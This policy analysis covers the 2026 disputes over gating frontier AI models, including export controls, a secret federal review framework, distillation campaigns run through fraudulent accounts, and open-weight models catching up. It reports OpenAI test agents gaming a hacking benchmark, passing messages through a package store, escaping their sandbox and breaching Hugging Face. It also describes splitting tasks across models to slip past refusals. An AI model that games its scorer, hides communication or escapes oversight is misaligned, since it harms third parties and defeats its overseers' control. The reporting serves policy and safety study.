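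The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Legion's law firm, links the dismissal to the return of international access and says the case raised broader questions about government authority. The suit left those questions unanswered. If officials can restrict a model for a few weeks and lift the controls before a judge rules, customers will have trouble getting a court to decide whether the restriction was legal.

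Anthropic did not challenge the directive in court. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperating may get a company a faster and better result than suing, and Anthropic did get its models back in under three weeks. But a company also has a reason not to sue if it expects to need the government's goodwill for its next release.

Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude. Because of that dispute, some observers suspected that the June directive was also aimed at Anthropic. In late August, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, a divided appeals court panel sided with the Pentagon in a separate case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's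 Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). These rulings concern what the government buys, so they don't settle whether it can stop others from using Claude. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were worried about more than one company, though they treated OpenAI more gently.

### An unpublished framework

The government's voluntary framework was due on August 1. In early July, officials were negotiating with AI companies over standards for releasing advanced models, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). In August, an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not publish the framework.

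On September 9, a coalition from the left and right was calling for the AI review framework to be published. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large AI companies had already read the framework, while the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Several senators had also written to ask for details.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether a company that joined could still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

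Classifying the test that decides which models are covered makes sense, because a published version could show attackers which skills worry the NSA most and let developers train their models to score below the threshold. The reason for keeping the ordinary procedures secret is less clear. Developers could plan releases much better if they knew how long a review takes, who makes the final decision and whether they can object. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. Whether that label is accurate depends largely on what happens to a company that refuses, which outsiders cannot check because the framework is secret.

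### The September accord

Over the summer, attention shifted from how customers might use agents to the agents' behavior during company testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models had reached systems outside their test environments. OpenAI's agents had accessed or probed American and Australian government websites without permission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

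On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems.
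2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, although according to the text, it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also describes the accord as an agreement to press ahead with self-policing.

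None of the accord's four layers covers which customers may use a model. A company could follow the accord fully and still sell its strongest agent to any paying customer and refuse to tell the government who its customers are. The accord matters for access mainly because it shows that by September the administration preferred to leave control with the companies, three months after it had approved OpenAI's customers by name.

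The day before the signing, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all because of safety concerns, a stricter limit on access than the government had requested in June. Three days earlier, it had paused the training of its most capable models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe these measures as voluntary. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

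By December, the public could use a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but both companies continued to vet people who wanted access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. The government still helps choose some of those users through Anthropic's Specialized Access tier.

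## Does gating keep capable agents from the people it is meant to exclude?

Someone turned away by Anthropic or OpenAI can use the same model through another person's account, split a job among several models so that none receives the whole plan, or download an open-weight model without needing approval. People used all three methods in 2026. The companies' checks still seem to have kept some people from the newest models for a while. Much of the debate is therefore about how long that lasts and who benefits in the meantime.

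### Accounts in other names

The best-documented cases involve other AI developers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so none of them could simply open an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

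| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, coordinating tools |

Anthropic says the companies used unofficial resellers that open accounts in bulk. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

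The 16 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 for each of the 24,000 accounts. A programmer with a coding agent could get through that many in a few busy days, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns, and Anthropic used metadata to identify particular researchers at the company.

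None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Training one model on another's answers is a common technique, as Anthropic acknowledges, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic complained that these companies did it covertly, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied in the summer, after American officials made a similar accusation about Kimi K3, a model Moonshot released on July 16. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had trained on the outputs of Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, which would leave little time for copying.

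Copying can start as soon as a model is on sale, which weakens that last argument. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Training on the model's answers takes longer, though, and the researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) saw no evidence of copying in K3's case. Some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations.

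In September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much of China's progress depends on the practice. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, since it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep chip export controls. I put more weight on the evidence that the accounts existed than on any estimate of how much they helped.

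The February bans didn't end the copying. In its September report, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Moonshot went further and passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presenting the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged between five and six requests per day, fewer than many ordinary chatbot subscribers send.

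Researchers at state institutions also gain access. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped a weapons programme. Anthropic writes that such users routinely evade its access controls, including through relays.

The tighter restrictions seem to have worked better. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted customers could use. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable 5, the public version with classifiers, but gave up after the classifiers spoiled its results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This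 case suggests that effective safeguards on one model can lead the people they stop to use models with weaker safeguards.

### How far behind are open models?

People whom American companies exclude can now download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu. The value of a restriction therefore depends on how soon an open model can do the same work as the restricted one.

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. A six-month lag means the best open model now scores what the best closed model scored six months ago. Epoch AI measured the gap in general ability in May, and its *Open-weight models* gives newer figures for particular skills. The UK AI Security Institute made its own estimate for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

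| Type of task | Measured by | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, combined index | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity | UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a test they have seen, and public answers may end up in the training data. Attacking an unfamiliar company network is more like taking a private test, so the longer figure may be the better guide there.

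The gap almost disappears on other work. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a mainstream coding leaderboard, according to Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026). Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, less than seven weeks after Fable 5 came out. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business grow. They contrast these models with DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, which impressed people but, in their view, did no economically valuable work.

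The most troubling case for access gating is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public. Five months later, in September, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits on its own at a comparable level, according to a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. About three months before that finding, Anthropic had predicted that other companies would need six to twelve months to reach that level.

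Open models also come with safeguards, but users can remove them. The committees estimate that removing them from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Running a large model is a separate expense. K3 is among the largest open models, so few people could run it at home, but a criminal group could rent the hardware.

The committees also describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, all within days of each other in late September and early October. They cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had an account to suspend, whether the attacker downloaded the model or used it through DeepSeek's own API.

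### The dispute over Chinese models

The strongest open models in these comparisons are Chinese, and in 2026 American officials argued over whether to restrict them. One tool was the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American companies need a licence to supply. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as of June, a panel of agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

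In July, Kimi K3 revived the idea of restricting Chinese models. ifeng's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Axios, describes several earlier proposals. One would have let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its safety and accepted liability for security incidents. Another would have used the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers. Officials who feared that heavy regulation would hold back innovation had blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

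On July 22, 179 American startups signed a letter warning that a full ban would put many of them out of business, because nearly half of the startups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other American companies published a second letter on July 24, which had 133 signatories by July 28. They argued that open weights make it cheaper to enter the AI industry and that a ban would set a precedent harmful to American open models. Huxiu reports that OpenAI signed late and Anthropic had not signed.

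David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of trying to use government power to eliminate open competitors. OpenAI's signature doesn't fit that accusation well, although both companies would probably gain customers from a ban.

The two sides were often arguing about different risks. The House committees worry that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models, which may behave in ways ordinary tests don't reveal and are hard to trace once renamed and adapted. A ban could reduce that dependence. It would do much less to keep a capable model from a hacker abroad, who could still download it, as ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help, but only at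 the right points in the supply chain.

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that by mid-October the US government had neither imposed a general ban nor put Chinese developers on the Entity List for copying. Zhou describes a narrower response: bans on government purchases, technical defences against copying, and support for American open models. In November the Commerce Department added a new rule, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers losing access to chips and American models' output. Such measures might make future Chinese models lag further behind, but they can't recall models already released, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

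### Dividing the work

An attacker may also combine an open model with a closed one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this by pairing a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that attempted them but usually failed. The strong model solved the difficult parts of a task, which looked harmless in isolation, and the weaker model did the easy, openly malicious parts. In some tests a person divided the task, and in others the weaker model did.

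Together, the strong model and the open model produced insecure code, hacking scripts and manipulative posts much more often than either did alone. The strong model's safeguards didn't have to fail, since it received only requests that it was right to answer. The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are a poor guide to today's systems, but a better open model can do more of the malicious work without help.

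Dividing a task works less well when the hardest step is also the most suspicious one. For example, chaining several flaws into a working browser attack is difficult, and any large part of that work is hard to disguise as routine programming. Splitting the task sensibly and combining the answers also takes some skill.

A commercial fraud from April 2026 is a simpler example, from outside the laboratory, of dividing work among models. According to Anthropic, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Claude wrote the messages for over 4,700 fake profiles, which reached at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. A small model from another provider suggested replies for hired workers and moderated photos, and an image model made the profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation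 showed how the studio made its money. Anthropic shared its findings with the other providers, but by then the apps had been in use for at least two weeks.

### When the agents belong to the developer

All of these routes start with an outsider, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent received software with a specified vulnerability, and had to exploit that vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that block such work for customers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

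Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another, 93% came from this group. The agents had been trained to be persistent, and they looked for ways to cheat.

The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store. Agents in earlier training runs had used that store to leave notes for one another. On June 27, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using the store as a message board. The staff on call let the test continue, a decision also reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The store crashed a week later, and OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken administrator control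 of it. The company closed the hole and resumed testing on July 7.

The next day, agents set up a new message board and got onto the internet through another flaw in the store. They found Hugging Face passwords and tokens that users had accidentally made public, and used them together with flaws in the site's systems. Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator access across several clusters of servers.

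METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents running used the message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent coordinated others, sending them hundreds of assignments.

OpenAI says the motive was to find the answers online. METR, which read the agents' reasoning with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how an automated scorer worked. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. METR relied heavily on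 AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records, and warns that those tools often made mistakes.

According to Capacity's *OpenAI AI model “lies and cheats” during test to exploit Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 a new alert led OpenAI's staff to other activity by the agents. On July 20, nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines, the staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

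Customer vetting could not have prevented this, since there was no customer to vet and the model that did most of the damage wasn't for sale. Limits on use might have prevented it. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran its models with the framework and instructions it gives Codex customers, and their tendency to break into infrastructure fell to less than 1% of what it had been. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI was testing its own product with hindsight, but the results suggest that its customers were working under stricter limits than its research agents.

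Hugging Face used an open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, to defend itself. Opponents of a ban on Chinese models cited this, and it is a fair point because the victim could download the same model that helps an attacker.

### What a few months are worth

Supporters of gating can accept most of this and still favor gating, because even a temporary restriction can give defenders a head start on repairs. Project Glasswing aimed to provide that head start.

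An illustrative calculation shows how much the length of the lead matters. Suppose defenders know of a set of flaws and fix half of the remaining ones every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still open is

(1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

If *h*, the time it takes to fix half of the open flaws, is two months, a two-month lead leaves 50% of the flaws open and a six-month lead leaves 12.5%. The five months between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's comparable model would leave about 18%. The share left open depends as much on the speed of repair as on the length of the lead.

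| Time to fix half the flaws | Open after 2 months | Open after 4 months | Open after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 months | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 79% | 63% | 50% |

The example assumes that defenders have the model from the first day and that attackers have nothing equal to it until the last. It also assumes that both would find the same flaws, that nobody introduces new ones, and that repairs continue at a steady pace. In practice, the easy repairs probably come first, and some owners never install updates. If owners never fixed a tenth of the flaws, a six-month lead at the two-month rate would leave about 21% open instead of 12.5%.

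Counting flaws also makes the lead look more protective than it is, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a company's systems had ten serious flaws at the start, each with a 12.5% chance of still being open after six months. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is still open is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. After two months it would be 99.9%. Even so, a company with one open flaw is safer than a company with ten, particularly if it has other defences.

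Glasswing's early repairs were slow enough that the two-month rate may be optimistic, at least for software that volunteers maintain.

The lead also depends on the attacker and the defender. A criminal who relies on open models may have been about five months behind Glasswing's members in building exploits, but a government with its own strong model or a reliable supply of stolen accounts could have been much closer. A bank that joined Glasswing in April had those five months, while a hospital that first got a comparable model in August had one month. At the two-month rate, the hospital would still have had 71% of its flaws open when Zhipu's model caught up.

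## What does gating cost, and who gains power from it?

Giving defenders a head start is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than gating causes, and most of the people who have to show identity documents, wait for approval or do without the model would never attack anyone. Any gate imposes some of these burdens. Better rules could avoid others, which resulted from how US officials acted in 2026, especially the June directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Gating also gives providers power over their customers, and the US government power over both.

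### Privacy

An agent's session usually reveals more than a chat does. The record can include a company's source code, the contents of any file the agent opened, and sometimes a password that a command printed by mistake. An identity check alone shows only that someone is a customer, but combined with stored sessions it also shows what that person is working on. This could endanger a researcher studying a government's spyware if a thief stole the records or a court ordered the provider to hand them over.

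Supporters of gating can reply that few people have to give up both anonymity and control of their stored sessions. Anthropic and OpenAI ask for ID only for certain models and abilities, and both have designed ways for business customers to keep control of their sessions. This is a good reply as long as the checks apply only to dangerous abilities. A nationality rule would require proof of citizenship even from people who want help with a spreadsheet. Vetted hackers lose anonymity under any form of gating, but a badly chosen rule like this one would take it from ordinary users too.

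### Defenders, small firms and researchers

According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a security researcher who reviewed the Amazon findings behind the June directive said the Amazon team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". Two days after the directive, security experts and executives asked the government to reconsider in an open letter. AI Village, a group of security researchers, says in *On Fable and Export Controls* that it helped draft the letter but accepts that governments have a right to regulate their companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls. Attackers could therefore still use models nearly as good as the one defenders had lost.

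A simple calculation shows when refusing a request does more good than harm. Suppose *a* attackers and *d* defenders would all ask a model for the same thing, such as a working exploit. Each attacker would do harm *H* with the answer, and has a chance *s* of getting an equally good one elsewhere. Each defender who gets no answer loses *L*. Refusing everyone pays off if

*aH*(1 − *s*) > *dL*.

The next table uses invented numbers: one attacker, 999 defenders, $1 million of harm and a $500 loss for each defender.

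| Situation | Harm prevented | Loss to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has no substitute | $1,000,000 | $499,500 |
| The attacker has an 80% chance of a substitute | $200,000 | $499,500 |
| Same, but vetting admits 90% of defenders | $200,000 | about $50,000 |

In this example, a blanket refusal is wasteful when attackers have a good substitute. Vetting makes the restriction worthwhile again, provided the vetting costs no more than about $150,000. The result depends heavily on *H*, which nobody knows well. For a biological attack, *H* could be so large that refusal is worthwhile even if most attackers have a substitute. For ordinary security work, the main task is to admit defenders quickly, because each wrongly rejected defender adds to the loss without stopping an attack.

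Small firms are less able to wait for access. Legion LegalTech, the legal-software company that sued over the directive, told the court that it competes in "a field defined by continuous access to the most capable models", according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S*. A plaintiff has reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic's other models were still available. But large institutions did regain access first. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that more than 100 American institutions had Mythos 5 again while the public was still waiting for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Any staged release favours organizations that the company or the government already knows. The wait was short in these cases, but an independent biologist still can't apply to OpenAI's programme.

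Researchers who test models may also need a company's permission to check that company's claims. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by Louise Marie Hurel of the British security think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's code of practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. Some security researchers don't know exactly what kind of access they have received. Hurel expects evaluators to need deeper access as models become more sophisticated. The EU's AI Office has a legal power to demand access that university laboratories usually lack.

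### Do large providers gain from the rules?

The fixed costs of compliance weigh most on small companies. Suppose identity checks, classifiers, investigators and lawyers cost an API provider $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, and 50% for one with $20 million. California's law exempts developers below a revenue threshold from most of its duties, but a law that required every API provider to vet its users would also cover small companies that host open-weight models. They might have to close or sell to a larger rival.

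Providers can also use safety rules to favour their own agent frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI limit the use of vetted access through other companies' software. These limits have a real safety purpose, but a customer may choose Claude Code or Codex only because approval is easier there. A regulator could reduce this advantage by making providers publish their security conditions and accept any framework that meets them.

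When Dario Amodei called for stricter regulation in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting to lock in its own dominance, and it soon was. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) notes that Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign the industry letter defending open weights, even after Google had joined OpenAI in signing it.

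A commercial motive doesn't make a safety rule wrong, and the evidence on motive is mixed. Anthropic kept supporting a government power to block releases after officials had taken its two best models off the market. A rule's effects are easier to judge than its supporters' motives. Hurel warns that a place on a government's list of trusted partners could become a commercial advantage in itself, and that would be true whatever the companies intended.

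### Dependence on the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating Anthropic's models when the June directive cut off its access, according to TNW (2026). The institute is a government laboratory, but neither that status nor close cooperation with Washington protected its access.

European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at a G7 summit in France a few days later. Hurel writes that they did not discuss the directive. Governments and firms were meanwhile working on alternatives:

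- The European Commission announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, with a strategy for open-source AI tools developed in the EU and a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure.
- A British industry coalition that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".
- Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models.
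- Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February.

The shutdown gave advocates of these projects a good example, but it is very unlikely to have caused them. Latam-GPT came four months earlier, and a package like the Commission's takes a long time to prepare. Hurel doubts that the projects will bring full independence, and expects tighter American restrictions to push developing countries towards Chinese open models. That would weaken gating, because American providers can't monitor or refuse customers who have left.

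Contracts offer limited protection. Microsoft had promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A lawsuit might eventually restore a service, but Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the directive it received, and no court was likely to rule that fast.

Christakis, a French law professor, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans shouldn't read the directive as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He thinks it may have reflected a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate reaction to one. American customers also lost access to the models, which supports his reading. But a hospital in Lyon has to consider what the US government can do as well as what it intended. Anthropic uses the same reasoning when it excludes Chinese-owned companies because of what the Chinese government could force them to do.

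Some dependence is unavoidable when the best closed models run on American companies' systems. But officials could have avoided the sudden cutoff by giving allies notice or exempting their government testers. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI with export controls, though it could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. If they are right, the cutoff hurt allies while adding very little security.

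### Is refusing access a free-speech question?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government, so OpenAI can turn a customer away for its own reasons without raising a constitutional question. The question arises when a law or an official requires the refusal, and it may also arise when officials only ask for it, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Whether the request to limit GPT-5.6 amounted to coercion would depend on what officials told OpenAI in private.

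A court would first have to decide whether the restriction affects speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required an export licence. With EFF's support, Bernstein persuaded the courts that source code can be protected expression. EFF now applies the same principle to AI models. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, answers that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion and add that *Bernstein* doesn't bind other courts.

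Weights matter less here because an API customer receives only text, and lawyers disagree about whether that text is speech.

Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that a model's output is protected speech, and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what AI may produce. Law professor Alexander Tsesis, whose article appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026), considers it important that language models have no intentions or consciousness. Salib takes a position in between, arguing that a model's output isn't protected speech but that the model is a tool that helps people speak and listen, like a loudspeaker, and that rules on such tools face a less strict legal test.

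Users may have a better free-speech claim than models or their developers. The Supreme Court has protected people's right to receive speech, even foreign propaganda. A programmer who loses access to Fable 5 could rely on that right, or argue that the model was a tool for the programmer's own writing. Mark and Scher prefer the second argument because they don't think a sound becomes speech just because someone hears it. The Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution, so an American customer would have a much stronger case than a French customer in France.

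If the First Amendment applies, requiring a licence to offer a model through an API would be an administrative prior restraint. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow such a requirement if it had clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify any refusal.

The June directive would do badly on this test. The Commerce Department had published no standard for when a model becomes too dangerous for foreigners. It took 18 days to lift the controls and had set no deadline for doing so. Legion could sue, but the government ended the controls before a judge ruled. In practice, Anthropic had to satisfy officials that the model was safe, whereas the fourth safeguard would have required officials to prove that it was unsafe.

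Courts can waive these safeguards for rules that regulate only the time, place or manner of speech, whatever its content. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that laws against models that could cause mass casualties target what a model does, not what it expresses. That argument works well for a rule against stealing passwords, but less well for a filter on instructions for making a virus, because the filter has to read the content. Mark and Scher think a court might apply strict scrutiny to such a filter, which would require a compelling public interest and a narrow rule.

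A narrow filter could survive even that. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by training them in law and peaceful conflict resolution. A rule that stops foreigners from using a general-purpose model to write a letter would be much harder to call narrow.

Legion also argued that the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" from government control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualify. But the amendment limits the president's emergency economic powers, and the Commerce Department had relied on a different statute.

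No court has settled whether access to a hosted model is constitutionally protected. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, nonetheless recommends building First Amendment safeguards into any licensing regime for weights. The same precaution makes sense for APIs, where the case for protection is probably stronger.

Retaliation raises a separate question because the speech at stake is the company's own, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Even protecting that speech has opponents, including the law professor Thomas Lee, whose article, listed in Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026), argues against giving AI companies constitutional rights in government contracts.

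### Power without published rules

The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls, the approval of OpenAI's customers and the secret review framework together amount to de facto licensing. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but says the combination lets the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it.

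The think tank describes how a president could abuse this power. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. They could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's political answers. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank offers no evidence that any of them has happened. It also allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but outsiders would have trouble telling a legitimate decision from a corrupt one under a secret procedure.

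The directive itself is a firmer reason for concern. Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter on June 16. According to Harvard Law Review, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet the letter covered foreigners from every country. It also didn't identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

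According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks defended the government's order by saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort after it refused. He said the bypass could help make a cyberweapon work. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless) adds that export controls have always covered intangible technology with military uses. These arguments could justify urgent action, but they don't explain why the order included Britain, or why the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

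Secrecy made even the government's motive uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report that officials were partly worried because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. If the report is true, it would justify a different remedy, such as searching for the group's accounts.

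### Should the government be able to block a release?

Anthropic objected to the June directive but wants the government to have this kind of power. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes legal authority to block or deter the release of models that pose catastrophic risks, with fines based on worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations. Developers would have to test their models and submit them to independent evaluation. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Amodei wanted a qualified third party to test for four risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The proposal came out on June 10, two days before the directive.

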